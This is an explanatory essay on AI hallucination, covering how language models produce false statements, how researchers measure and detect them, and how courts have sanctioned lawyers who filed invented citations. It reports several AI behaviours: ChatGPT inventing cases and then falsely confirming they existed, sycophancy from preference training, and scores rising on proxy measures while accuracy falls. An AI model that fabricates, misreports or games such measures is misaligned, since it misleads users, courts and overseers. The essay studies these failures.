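# Is AI hallucination a technical fault or a social and ethical problem?

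## What hallucination is and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on such models, which sometimes hallucinate. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that a language model generates. Some researchers treat them as an engineering defect to measure and reduce. Others hold that hallucination is also, or mainly, a question of who is responsible for false statements and who decides what a model ought to say.

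An invented court citation shows how people can disagree about what kind of problem a falsehood is. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents on a freight company's liability for spoiled goods. The reply includes *Marlow v. Pemberton Freight*, with a court, a year, a page reference and a one-sentence summary of the ruling, but no court ever heard the case. (This example is fictional, but invented citations have appeared in real court filings since 2023.) The lawyer pastes the citation into a brief, signs it and files it. Opposing counsel spends an afternoon looking for the case, and the judge's clerk finds nothing.

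The failure can reasonably be located at several points, and much of the dispute is between people who choose different ones. The model generated a case that does not exist. The product displayed it in the same type as the genuine cases beside it, with no link to a database of judgments and no sign of doubt, and a company had decided to sell the product in that form. The lawyer did not look the case up, although her job includes reading the cases she cites. The court caught the citation only because somebody there checked; otherwise a ruling might have relied on it. Earlier still, people chose how to train the model and which tests to use to compare it with its rivals.

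### How a model comes to produce a false statement

A model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*, put the average English token at about three quarters of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of small predictions:

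p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this loop checks whether a case exists. After "Marlow v.", a likely continuation is a company name, then a volume number, then an abbreviation for a series of law reports. Each step is plausible, and together they produce a citation. As Sharpton and colleagues say of scientific references, a model may generate citation-like text whether or not the citation exists.

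The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. This stage produces the base model. OpenAI points out that the text carries no labels for true and false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Spelling and brackets follow patterns, and errors in them disappear as models grow, but arbitrary facts follow no pattern. The post compares such facts to a set of pet photographs labelled with each pet's birthday, because no program, however advanced, could learn to work out the birthday from the picture. A model can learn the form of a legal citation, but which citations are real is much closer to an arbitrary fact.

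A person's birthday may appear only once in the training text, in an obituary, while a published work usually appears many times, on its author's web page, in catalogues and in other people's references. Because of this repetition, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, would expect few invented references, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucination. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a plain database would. Reported court judgments, which later courts cite repeatedly, presumably pose the same puzzle.

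Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones the raters prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same team's work, lists this among the techniques that have reduced hallucination, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The method has a side effect, which Sharpton and colleagues describe as a systematic tendency to agree with the user. This puts a lawyer who asks for authority in favour of her client in an awkward position, because an answer that agrees with her may not be accurate.

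The lawyer is using a product, and the model is only one part of it. Many chatbots now add web search, or fetch documents for the model to use in its answer, which is called retrieval. That would probably have helped with *Marlow*. But a model given the right judgment can still misreport it, and according to Sharpton and colleagues, such tools move the work of verification elsewhere but don't eliminate it.

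Two more terms, calibration and abstention, recur throughout the debate. Calibration is agreement between probabilities and results. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for her other percentages. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for its model GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities matched its results well before reinforcement learning. Models may become less calibrated after post-training.

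Calibration does not stop a model from stating falsehoods. A model that assigns equal probability to all 365 possible birthdays may be perfectly calibrated, but any date it prints will almost certainly be wrong, and the date alone does not show how unlikely it was to be right. The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Its three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

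The instruction had invited abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". OpenAI sorts responses to a factual question into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, because marking them only right or wrong would lump errors and abstentions together. It is easy to build a model that never hallucinates by making it answer "I don't know" to every question, but nobody would want it. How often a model should abstain depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and that differs between a trivia quiz and a legal brief.

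### Contradicting the source and contradicting the world

Researchers usually divide hallucinations by what they contradict. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt or an accompanying document. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary in which the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article stated that the regulator approved it in 2019. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or real-world facts. *Marlow* is extrinsic. If the lawyer had uploaded a genuine judgment and received a summary in which the losing side won, the hallucination would have been intrinsic.

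The practical difference is in how people check for each error. Anyone can compare a summary with the document it summarises. To find out that *Marlow* does not exist, someone has to search a record of decided cases outside the conversation and trust that the record is complete.

Authors define hallucination differently. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a prompt which states that Google was founded in 2001 and an answer that gives 1998. The answer is correct but contradicts the prompt, so the paper counts it as an intrinsic hallucination. It would not be one under the plainer definition, a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact, though a company that wants its chatbot to stick to its own documents might still be unhappy with it. Karen Emslie's article in Communications of the ACM calls output extrinsic when the source material cannot verify it, so an extrinsic hallucination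 may also turn out to be true.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, reflect these choices. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from low factuality, which means getting facts wrong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) justifies this separation on the grounds that judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, while hallucination can be judged against the evidence the model was supposed to use. Two tests can therefore give different hallucination rates for the same model without either being wrong, and a claim that hallucination has fallen by half means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

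### Cause, responsibility and remedy

People in this debate tend to conflate three questions: what causes the falsehood, who is responsible for it, and what would reduce the harm. Answering one does not settle the others.

Even if everyone agreed that next-token prediction caused *Marlow*, they could still disagree about whether the developer, the seller or the lawyer should answer for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and her action was faulty. Explaining how the model works helps establish causation but doesn't show that anyone acted faultily. People who didn't do the damage may also be accountable because they can pay, can explain what happened, or hold a certain office. The paper also draws on four questions from the political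 scientist Mark Bovens: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In *Marlow*, most of these questions have several possible answers. The lawyer owes the court an explanation, the vendor may owe the lawyer one, and the client, whose case has suffered, might reasonably want one from both.

The same paper revisits four barriers to accountability that one of its authors, Helen Nissenbaum, described in 1996. Many people contribute to a system, so no one person seems to have caused the harm. Developers may dismiss errors as bugs because all software has them. People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. And companies own software while their terms of service disclaim liability for it. The point about bugs matters here because calling *Marlow* a bug can serve as an excuse, even though it sounds like a statement about its cause.

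Knowing who is responsible does not settle what the remedy should be either. Even if the lawyer is wholly to blame because she signed the brief, the cheapest way to keep fabricated citations out of court might still be for the vendor to check each citation against a database before displaying it. And a technical cause does not necessarily require a technical remedy. Sharpton and colleagues trace hallucination to the way models generate text, but most of their recommendations are about how people use the models. They say researchers should write careful prompts, then adapt their checks to how verifiable the output is, how much they know about the subject and how serious an error would be.

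### What "technical bug" can mean

Programmers use the word "bug" loosely. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, a paper on debugging, lists four meanings in its glossary, including a defect in the code and the failure that the user sees. In the dispute over hallucination, the phrase "technical bug" covers at least three separate claims.

One is that the system has departed from what it was designed to do. Monperrus (2018), in *Automatic Software Repair*, defines a bug as a deviation between a program's expected behavior and what actually happened, and notes that this always presupposes an observer or a specification. Whether hallucination is a bug therefore depends on whose expectations count. *Marlow* meets the objective of pretraining, which is to produce likely text, and Sharpton and colleagues write that hallucination is "not a malfunction". But it departs from OpenAI's published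 rules for its models, which rank a wrong answer below no answer. Monperrus prefers "expected" to "intended" because he thinks the user's viewpoint is the one that matters, and the lawyer certainly expected a real case.

Another claim is that the cause lies inside the system. The engineering standard cited in *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) distinguishes a fault (an incorrect step, process or data definition in the program) from the error it produces in the program's state and from the failure that someone observes. With *Marlow* the failure is obvious, but nobody can point to an incorrect line of code. Some hallucinations have a fairly clear internal cause. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. Models receive such a word in chunks, for example D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1,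 a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spells the word letter by letter and gets the answer right. Other causes lie outside the system. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* attributes some hallucinations to vague or misleading prompts, and Kalai and colleagues attribute their persistence partly to the tests developers use to choose between models.

The remaining claim, that engineers can remove the error unaided, has the largest practical consequences. In the debugging glossary, a fix removes the defect, while a workaround leaves it in. Retrieval looks more like a workaround, because the underlying model still generates text in the same way. OpenAI does speak of a "straightforward fix", which is for tests to penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty. But according to the paper behind the post, influential leaderboards, the public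 rankings of models, would also have to adopt the change, and one laboratory's engineers cannot make that happen alone.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Even if hallucination follows from the design, engineers may be able to change the design, and hallucination may be impossible to remove completely even if its cause is internal. When Cossio denies that hallucination is merely a "bug", he means that better training or a better architecture could never eradicate it. Someone could accept that and still think the cause is entirely technical.

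### The positions

Those who see hallucination as an engineering defect argue that it has identifiable causes in how developers train and test models, so developers can measure and reduce it. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are neither a mysterious glitch nor inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

Those who see hallucination as a social and ethical problem focus on the people affected by false statements and on who has the power to decide what counts as true. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute told Communications of the ACM that tuning models on human responses gives their providers a lot of power "to determine what is true or what is not true". On this view, a lower error rate would be welcome but would not settle who is responsible for the remaining errors.

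Others think that the problem is both technical and social, and that neither kind of remedy is enough alone. Kalai and colleagues lean this way when they call the persistence of hallucination "socio-technical", although they are referring to tests and leaderboards, a much narrower concern than courts, professional duties and public oversight. All four are also contributors to OpenAI's post, which proposes a straightforward fix, so people do not divide neatly between these positions.

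## A fault to be measured and repaired, from 2018

Researchers were treating hallucination as an engineering defect well before chatbots came into wide use, but the word had earlier described something useful. *Hallucinating Faces*, by Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade (2000), described a program meant to enlarge faces in surveillance footage, where a face often covers only a few pixels. The program learned from frontal photographs how light and dark usually vary across a face, then used this to fill in detail the camera had not recorded. The enlarged picture had 16 to 64 times as many pixels, and the paper called the extra ones "in effect, hallucinated". Baker and Kanade's *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002) called their method a hallucination algorithm and reported that it beat earlier methods on faces and printed text.

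The later fault resembles this technique in that a program fills a gap with whatever its examples make likely. That is harmless in a family album, but a detective who used an enlarged face to identify a suspect would be in roughly the same position as the lawyer with *Marlow*, relying on detail that nobody had observed.

Around 2018, "hallucination" came to mean an error. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material". They could find these translations with a simple search, and thought them very damaging to users' trust. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues applied the word to programs that describe photographs. One program wrote that a woman on the phone was sitting on a bench when there was no bench in the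 picture.

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) brought this work under a single definition of hallucination as content that is nonsensical or "unfaithful to the provided source content". This covers more than plausible falsehoods. It includes true statements that the source does not contain, and Ji and colleagues even count a model reciting somebody's real email address from its training data. The definition suited translation, captioning and summarisation, where there is always a source to check against. For open questions, they found no standard definition yet, and most researchers treated world knowledge as the source.

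### Counting errors

With a source to hand, researchers could count errors. Rohrbach and colleagues took a list of 80 kinds of object and a collection of photographs in which people had marked and described what was there. Their program mapped the words of each generated caption onto the list (so that "player" counted as a person) and looked for objects that the photograph did not contain. The main measure is a simple fraction:

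CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

Across the models tested, the hallucination rate ranged from 7.4% to 17.7%. The researchers also compared the errors with the guesses of a second program that saw only the words so far, not the picture. In one caption, "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", there was no fork in the picture, but "fork" was the word-only program's first guess. The models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that matched the word-only program's guesses, which fits the account of hallucination as likely text that has not been checked.

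The figure was much higher for summaries of news articles. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had four systems write a one-sentence summary of each of 500 BBC articles. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article and marked any words that the article did not support. Depending on the system, between 73% and 79% of the summaries contained a hallucination on which all three annotators agreed. These systems are long obsolete, so the figures are only of historical interest.

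Of the journalists' own sentences, 77% contained material that was not in the article. The journalists had added background they knew, such as a person's office, and the researchers presumed that these additions were true. Most of the software's additions were not true. All three annotators accepted as true only about one in ten of the best system's hallucinated summaries. A test of faithfulness to the article alone would have rated the BBC journalists no better than the programs. The difference showed only in a second test, in which annotators could use Wikipedia and Google.

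The same data pointed to a cause, since the systems had learned from summaries that often included information not found in their articles. Ji and colleagues name this mismatch as the main way that data produces hallucination, because it teaches a model to add things. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) found something similar in translation. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, they show that specific patterns of noise in the training text can produce two typical kinds of hallucination. In these cases hallucination looks like an ordinary fault, because an engineer can find its cause in the data and remove it.

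### Retrieval and preference training

A general chatbot has more causes of error than a summariser, and Cossio sorts them by whether they lie in the data, the model or the prompt. Retrieval is a remedy for gaps and outdated facts in the training data. The software turns the user's question into a search, fetches the passages that match best, and pastes them into the prompt with an instruction to answer from them. The model then generates text as usual, but the correct words are now in its prompt, which makes them more likely to appear in the answer.

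This can go wrong at each step. The collection may lack the relevant judgment, the search may miss it, or the model may misread what it receives. Suppose the lawyer's search returns a real case about a warehouse, and the model describes it as a case about a carrier. The citation would pass a database check, so the mistake is harder to catch than *Marlow* was.

Pretraining favours likely text whether or not it is true, and training on human preferences addresses this cause of hallucination. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. Because people could not rate every answer, developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. When raters spot a falsehood, they mark the answer down, and the model becomes less likely to produce similar falsehoods.

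But the rater has to spot it, and someone without a legal database might well prefer *Marlow*, complete with court and page number, to an admission that the model found nothing. When developers optimise a score that stands in for quality, the score can rise while accuracy falls. An early parallel comes from image captioning, where the score was calculated automatically from how closely a caption resembled captions written by people. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models before and after training that aimed directly at this score. In one, the score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. That share also rose in two other models, stayed level in one and fell slightly in one. The researchers suspected that the score did not penalise invented objects enough.

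They also tested a model trained to write captions that another program could not distinguish from human ones. Its scores on the standard measures fell, but hallucination also dropped, from 10.7% to 8.2%. So optimising a stand-in for quality doesn't always make errors more common; the effect depends on whether the stand-in detects them.

### Asking the same question several times

Other repairs leave the model unchanged and try to catch its errors afterwards. When a model has no firm basis for an answer, its guesses tend to vary from one attempt to the next, as with the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, uses this variation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as generating several responses to one prompt and checking whether the others support the claims in the main response. It needs no database and no access to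 the model's internal numbers.

Semantic entropy turns the same idea into a measurement. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and here it measures the spread of meanings. The program samples several answers and sorts them into groups that mean the same thing. In the original version, two answers share a group if each one implies the other, and a separate language program makes that judgment. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

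H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The result is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and increases as their meanings diverge. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the software flags or withholds the answer.

Suppose the lawyer's software asks a model five times for the leading case on spoiled freight, and the right answer is *Ashby v. Northern Carriers* (fictional, like *Marlow*). All five answers name *Ashby* but in different words, such as a full citation or "the Ashby decision". They form one group by meaning, with a share of 1, so H = 0 and the answer passes, although a program that compared wording would count five different answers.

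With a less well-trained model, two answers name *Marlow* and the other three name three further cases. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.33

The maximum for five answers is ln 5, about 1.61, so these answers are widely scattered and the software flags the result. The lawyer then either never sees *Marlow* or sees it with a warning.

Now suppose that *Marlow* first appeared as a made-up citation on a web page, other sites copied it, and hundreds of copies ended up in the training text. The model names *Marlow* five times out of five, so H is zero, as it was for *Ashby*. The software passes the false citation to the lawyer, perhaps with a high-confidence label.

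More samples would not help. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), which describes a test with 25 samples per prompt, classes semantic entropy as a function only of the model's own probabilities. If the model assigns almost all of its probability to one falsehood, its answers will show almost no variation for the method to detect. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the method as detecting only a subset of hallucinations, known as confabulations. The method can also flag correct answers. If the lawyer had asked for any case on spoiled freight, five different answers might all have been correct.

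It is less certain why the semantic entropy check works. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports one explanation, that models are fairly well calibrated, so scattered answers reflect a real lack of knowledge. If so, post-training such as preference training could weaken the check by making a model less calibrated.

Another drawback is the extra computation, because the model must answer every question several times. The probes in that paper's title are small programs that estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal numbers. On Llama-2-7B, an older model from Meta, they fell short of methods that use ten times as much computation. There is some reason to think such probes could improve, since *Capability Self-Assessment* cites signs that models represent internally whether a question is answerable, even when they invent an answer. But outsiders cannot read the internals of a commercial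 model. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a substitute for a related measure, the model's uncertainty about each token. The substitute takes less computation and uses a different, open model to score the text. The paper notes that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the answer.

### Late-2025 models with and without search

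*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a broad test of these abilities that Google researchers ran on 15 commercial models. One part has 2,104 factual questions that the models must answer from memory. Another has 1,884 questions, many requiring several steps, that the models answer using the same web search tool. A program compares each response with a known answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table gives percentages for four of the models. The "wrong" columns show what remains after subtracting the correct and unattempted responses, so they may include a few that the program could not classify.

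| Model | Memory: correct | Memory: declined | Memory: wrong | Search: correct | Search: declined | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 14.0 | 55.5 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 67.9 | 22.5 | 9.6 |

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30% from memory and 73% with search, but the table doesn't show how much search helped because the two parts use different questions. The researchers chose the memory questions because five other models had all failed them, and they dropped from the search set anything that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Neither set resembles ordinary use. The paper makes a closer comparison in an early trial on two-step questions, where Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with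 it. That gain is much smaller, though it comes from older models. The table does show that, with a search tool, these four models still gave a wrong answer to roughly one question in ten.

A third part of the test gives the model a document, such as a legal or medical text, instead of having it search, and tells it to answer only from that document. An answer counts as accurate only if the text supports every claim in it and it properly addresses the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0%, even though it did far better both from memory and with search. Retrieval may therefore find the right document more often without the model becoming more faithful to it.

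These last figures are less reliable than they look, because two other language models judged the answers. Cheng and colleagues checked the judges against 320 answers that people had already rated. The published percentages imply that 68 of these were unsupported, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and GPT-5 caught 46. GPT-5 also rejected 69 of the 252 good answers. A judge that approved every answer would have agreed with the human raters more often than either model did, but found no hallucinations. The published margins of error, about two points either way for most models, presumably don't account for the judges' mistakes.

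### How far measurement can go

The best argument for the engineering view is that all this work went ahead without anyone settling what truth is or whether a program can lie. People who disagree about both can still agree that there is no bench in the photograph, and once they can count such errors, they can test whether a change reduces them. Maynez and colleagues chose among four systems' summaries using an automatic test of whether the article implied the summary, which raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5%. The gain was modest, but achieving it didn't require anyone to decide who was to blame for the unfaithful summaries. Courts could likewise argue for years over liability for invented citations while better software reduced the number that reached them.

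Some surveys are organised around this division of labour. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) place hallucination under "intrinsic security", which covers failures in the model itself, and put legal duties and accountability in a separate layer. They accept that hallucination can do serious harm in medicine or finance, but think the failure can be studied in the model first.

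The argument holds best where the facts are not in dispute, and researchers tend to choose such cases. For the memory questions, Cheng and colleagues required that Wikipedia support each answer and that the answer be unlikely to change. Their annotators had to mark an answer inaccurate if they found sources on both sides. These rules are sensible for a test, which needs an answer key. But they make a good score weak evidence of how a model handles questions on which people disagree, and those are the questions where people are more likely to ask who decides what is true.

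Even there, most methods measure a proxy for truth. Preference training relies on raters' approval, semantic entropy on agreement among the model's own answers, and tests with a supplied document on whether another program classifies the answer as supported. People can exploit a proxy deliberately, and an optimisation process can do so without anyone intending it. Maynez and colleagues warn that a system could pass their automatic test by copying out the first sentence of every article. Cheng and colleagues had to guard against answers too vague to be wrong. Their example is a reply to a request for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, which said that it was renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The reply was fully supported by the document but taught the user nothing.

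The same problem appears when a model declines to answer. Of the 15 models, GPT-5 mini gave the fewest wrong answers from memory, about 16%, by declining two questions in three, and it came fourteenth for correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 76% correct but was wrong more often, at 22%. GPT-5 mini hallucinates less if one counts wrong answers out of all questions, but Gemini 3 Pro hallucinates less if one counts only the questions attempted, because GPT-5 mini was wrong about half the time when it did answer. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

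Engineers can measure this trade-off precisely and still not know where on it to stop. Ji and colleagues observe that researchers tolerate very little hallucination in summaries but more in open conversation, where they also want the program to be engaging. Users also disagree. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people who relied on automatic image captions, in which some preferred captions that left nothing out and others preferred correct ones.

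## Who answers for a false statement, from 2023

Engineers can leave open how often a model may be wrong, but a judge who finds an invented case in a brief has to decide what happens to the brief and the person who signed it. Since 2023, courts, tribunals and regulators have considered the responsibility of people who use a model's output, companies that offer chatbots to the public, and developers. Most rulings so far concern users.

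### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted legal support for the argument that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, but his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then to provide supporting cases, then to show him more, and it made the cases up. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing after reading it for style, without looking at any of the cases.

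Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that Avianca's lawyers had reported being unable to find most of the cases. Schwartz had searched for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without success, and had assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. When the court ordered copies, Mata's lawyers filed excerpts that also came from ChatGPT. The *Varghese* excerpt named real judges and cited further cases, several of which did not exist either. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available in the main legal databases.

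Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research. He applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates chatbots. Under the rule, anyone who files a paper certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A mistaken statement of law does not breach the rule by itself. Castel found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning that the cases were fake and had then misled the court. He imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which the law firm was jointly liable. He also wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca questioned the cases.

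A benchmark would mark *Marlow* wrong however it came about, but a court applying Rule 11 would judge the lawyer by what she did before she filed it and how she behaved once somebody challenged it. Two lawyers could therefore file the same invented citation and be treated quite differently.

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* shows how serious the consequences can be. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued a group of online sellers in New York for trademark infringement, among other claims. Steven Feldman represented one of the sellers, Affable, and in June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Joel MacMull, who represented a different defendant, checked the citations. He found at least thirteen cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. He emailed Feldman a list and gave him a day to withdraw the brief. Feldman blamed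 his loss of access to a legal database and asked MacMull to check a corrected draft. He also falsely claimed to have told the court already. MacMull then told the court himself.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes two more filings with the same fault in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026). When ordered to explain himself, Feldman sent a letter with a quotation that he attributed to *Mata*, but that came from a law firm's web article about the case. While awaiting a hearing, he filed another brief citing *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, another nonexistent case. The real *Himmelstein* case concerned a different company, and Feldman had cited it correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

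At the hearing, Failla told him that a quarter of the cases in his first brief did not exist, and he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60. He said he had found cases through Google and put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, and he admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. Failla did not believe much of his account, but noted that he would have broken Rule 11 even if all of it were true, because he had cited cases without reading them.

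The invented citations were easy to detect. One of the two volume and page references for *Himmelstein v. Comcast* leads to a criminal appeal in another part of the country, and the other to a dispute about pet shops. A program that compared each case name with the case printed at that reference would have caught both. Feldman's three rounds of software either skipped this comparison or did not do it properly. He suspected that one of those rounds had introduced the errors.

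In February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its defence. She called this an extraordinary step and first weighed whether Feldman had acted in bad faith, whom he had harmed, whether there was a pattern, whether he had corrected the errors, and whether he was likely to repeat them. She gave the pattern great weight. Feldman had kept filing unchecked citations after explicit warnings, although he could have used the major databases for free at a bar association library.

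The heaviest loss therefore fell on a client who had not written the briefs. Failla relied on a Supreme Court rule that a party is bound by its lawyer's actions. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out, the client's remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

According to the National Law Review (2026), Failla also ordered Feldman in October 2026 to pay MacMull's side $38,877.59 in fees and costs for the work of exposing his false citations. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. Feldman argued that the work had been unnecessary. Failla answered that courts depend on lawyers to point out their opponents' false citations and that MacMull had saved the court a good deal of time.

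### How much the other side should check

Less than two months after the default judgment, a federal appeals court dealt with a brief whose false citations the opposing lawyers had missed. Danuta Dec was challenging a refusal by the immigration authorities, and her lawyer's brief cited two cases and a quotation that did not exist. In *Dec v. Mullin*, Chief Judge Brennan (2026) admonished the lawyer but imposed no other penalty, because the errors were few, they mostly supported an undisputed point, and the lawyer had apologised. He added that the government's lawyers' failure to notice the false citations "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

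Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reads that remark as a call for shared vigilance that creates no formal duty to audit an opponent's brief. The law firm contrasts it with a bankruptcy case from April 2026, in which opposing lawyers spotted invented citations and told the other side, who then reported their own mistake to the court. The remark in *Dec* and the fee award in *Flycatcher* give lawyers some reason to check each other's work, but it may still be unclear who pays for the checking when the citations turn out to be genuine.

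Dec's lawyer denied using AI. She thought she had copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find, and the court considered her denial plausible. If she was right, the falsehood, which may have begun in a chatbot, had appeared in at least one other lawyer's document before it reached the judges. She had the same duty to check it either way. Brennan wrote that such violations waste time and cause confusion "whether AI-related or not".

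The seriousness of the error still affected the outcome. In another immigration appeal, the same court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained far more errors. About half of the cases he cited either did not exist or were falsely labeled as that court's own decisions, according to Municipal Minute's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026).

People without lawyers have the same duty because Rule 11 covers anyone who files a paper in a federal case. In September 2026, a federal judge in Colorado struck out objections filed by Antonio Miller, a member of the armed forces who was representing himself in a tax dispute. The National Law Review reports that some of his citations named the wrong court, while others correctly cited real cases but misdescribed them, once claiming the opposite of what the case held. The judge held that he was still responsible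 for making sure his authorities supported his points and ordered him to explain why she should not sanction him.

This seems harsher than in *Mata*. A lawyer has training and, usually, a database. Someone like Miller may be using a chatbot because he cannot afford a lawyer, and may not know that a citation that looks normal can be false. The court still has to protect the other party, who must answer the brief whoever wrote it. Striking out the false material does that without anyone having to decide how much Miller was to blame, but he loses his arguments along with the citations.

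### What a rising count can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. A typical entry, for a British immigration case of November 2025, records one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones, lists the tool as "Implied", and gives the outcome as a referral to the lawyer's professional regulator.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026), which counted the rows in a downloaded copy of the table. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) still gave the figure as more than 2,000 in November.

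Not all of the 2,184 rows in the table involve a punished lawyer. In the American rows, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve a lawyer. Of those 587, the table marks 116, about a fifth, as having led to a professional sanction. A sum of money is attached to 158, with a median of $3,000, but these sums include awards of the other side's fees as well as penalties. The remaining rows include warnings and orders to explain. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British tracker, and the hundred cases he announced in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) include suspected ones.

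The total also doesn't show how often lawyers file invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without anyone noticing a problem. If lawyers filed 10,000 briefs written with AI one year and 40,000 the next, and the share containing an invented case fell from 2% to 1%, the number of bad briefs would still double, from 200 to 400. The total would also rise if judges became more willing to write about the problem, or if lawyers like MacMull checked more often because a court might pay them for it.

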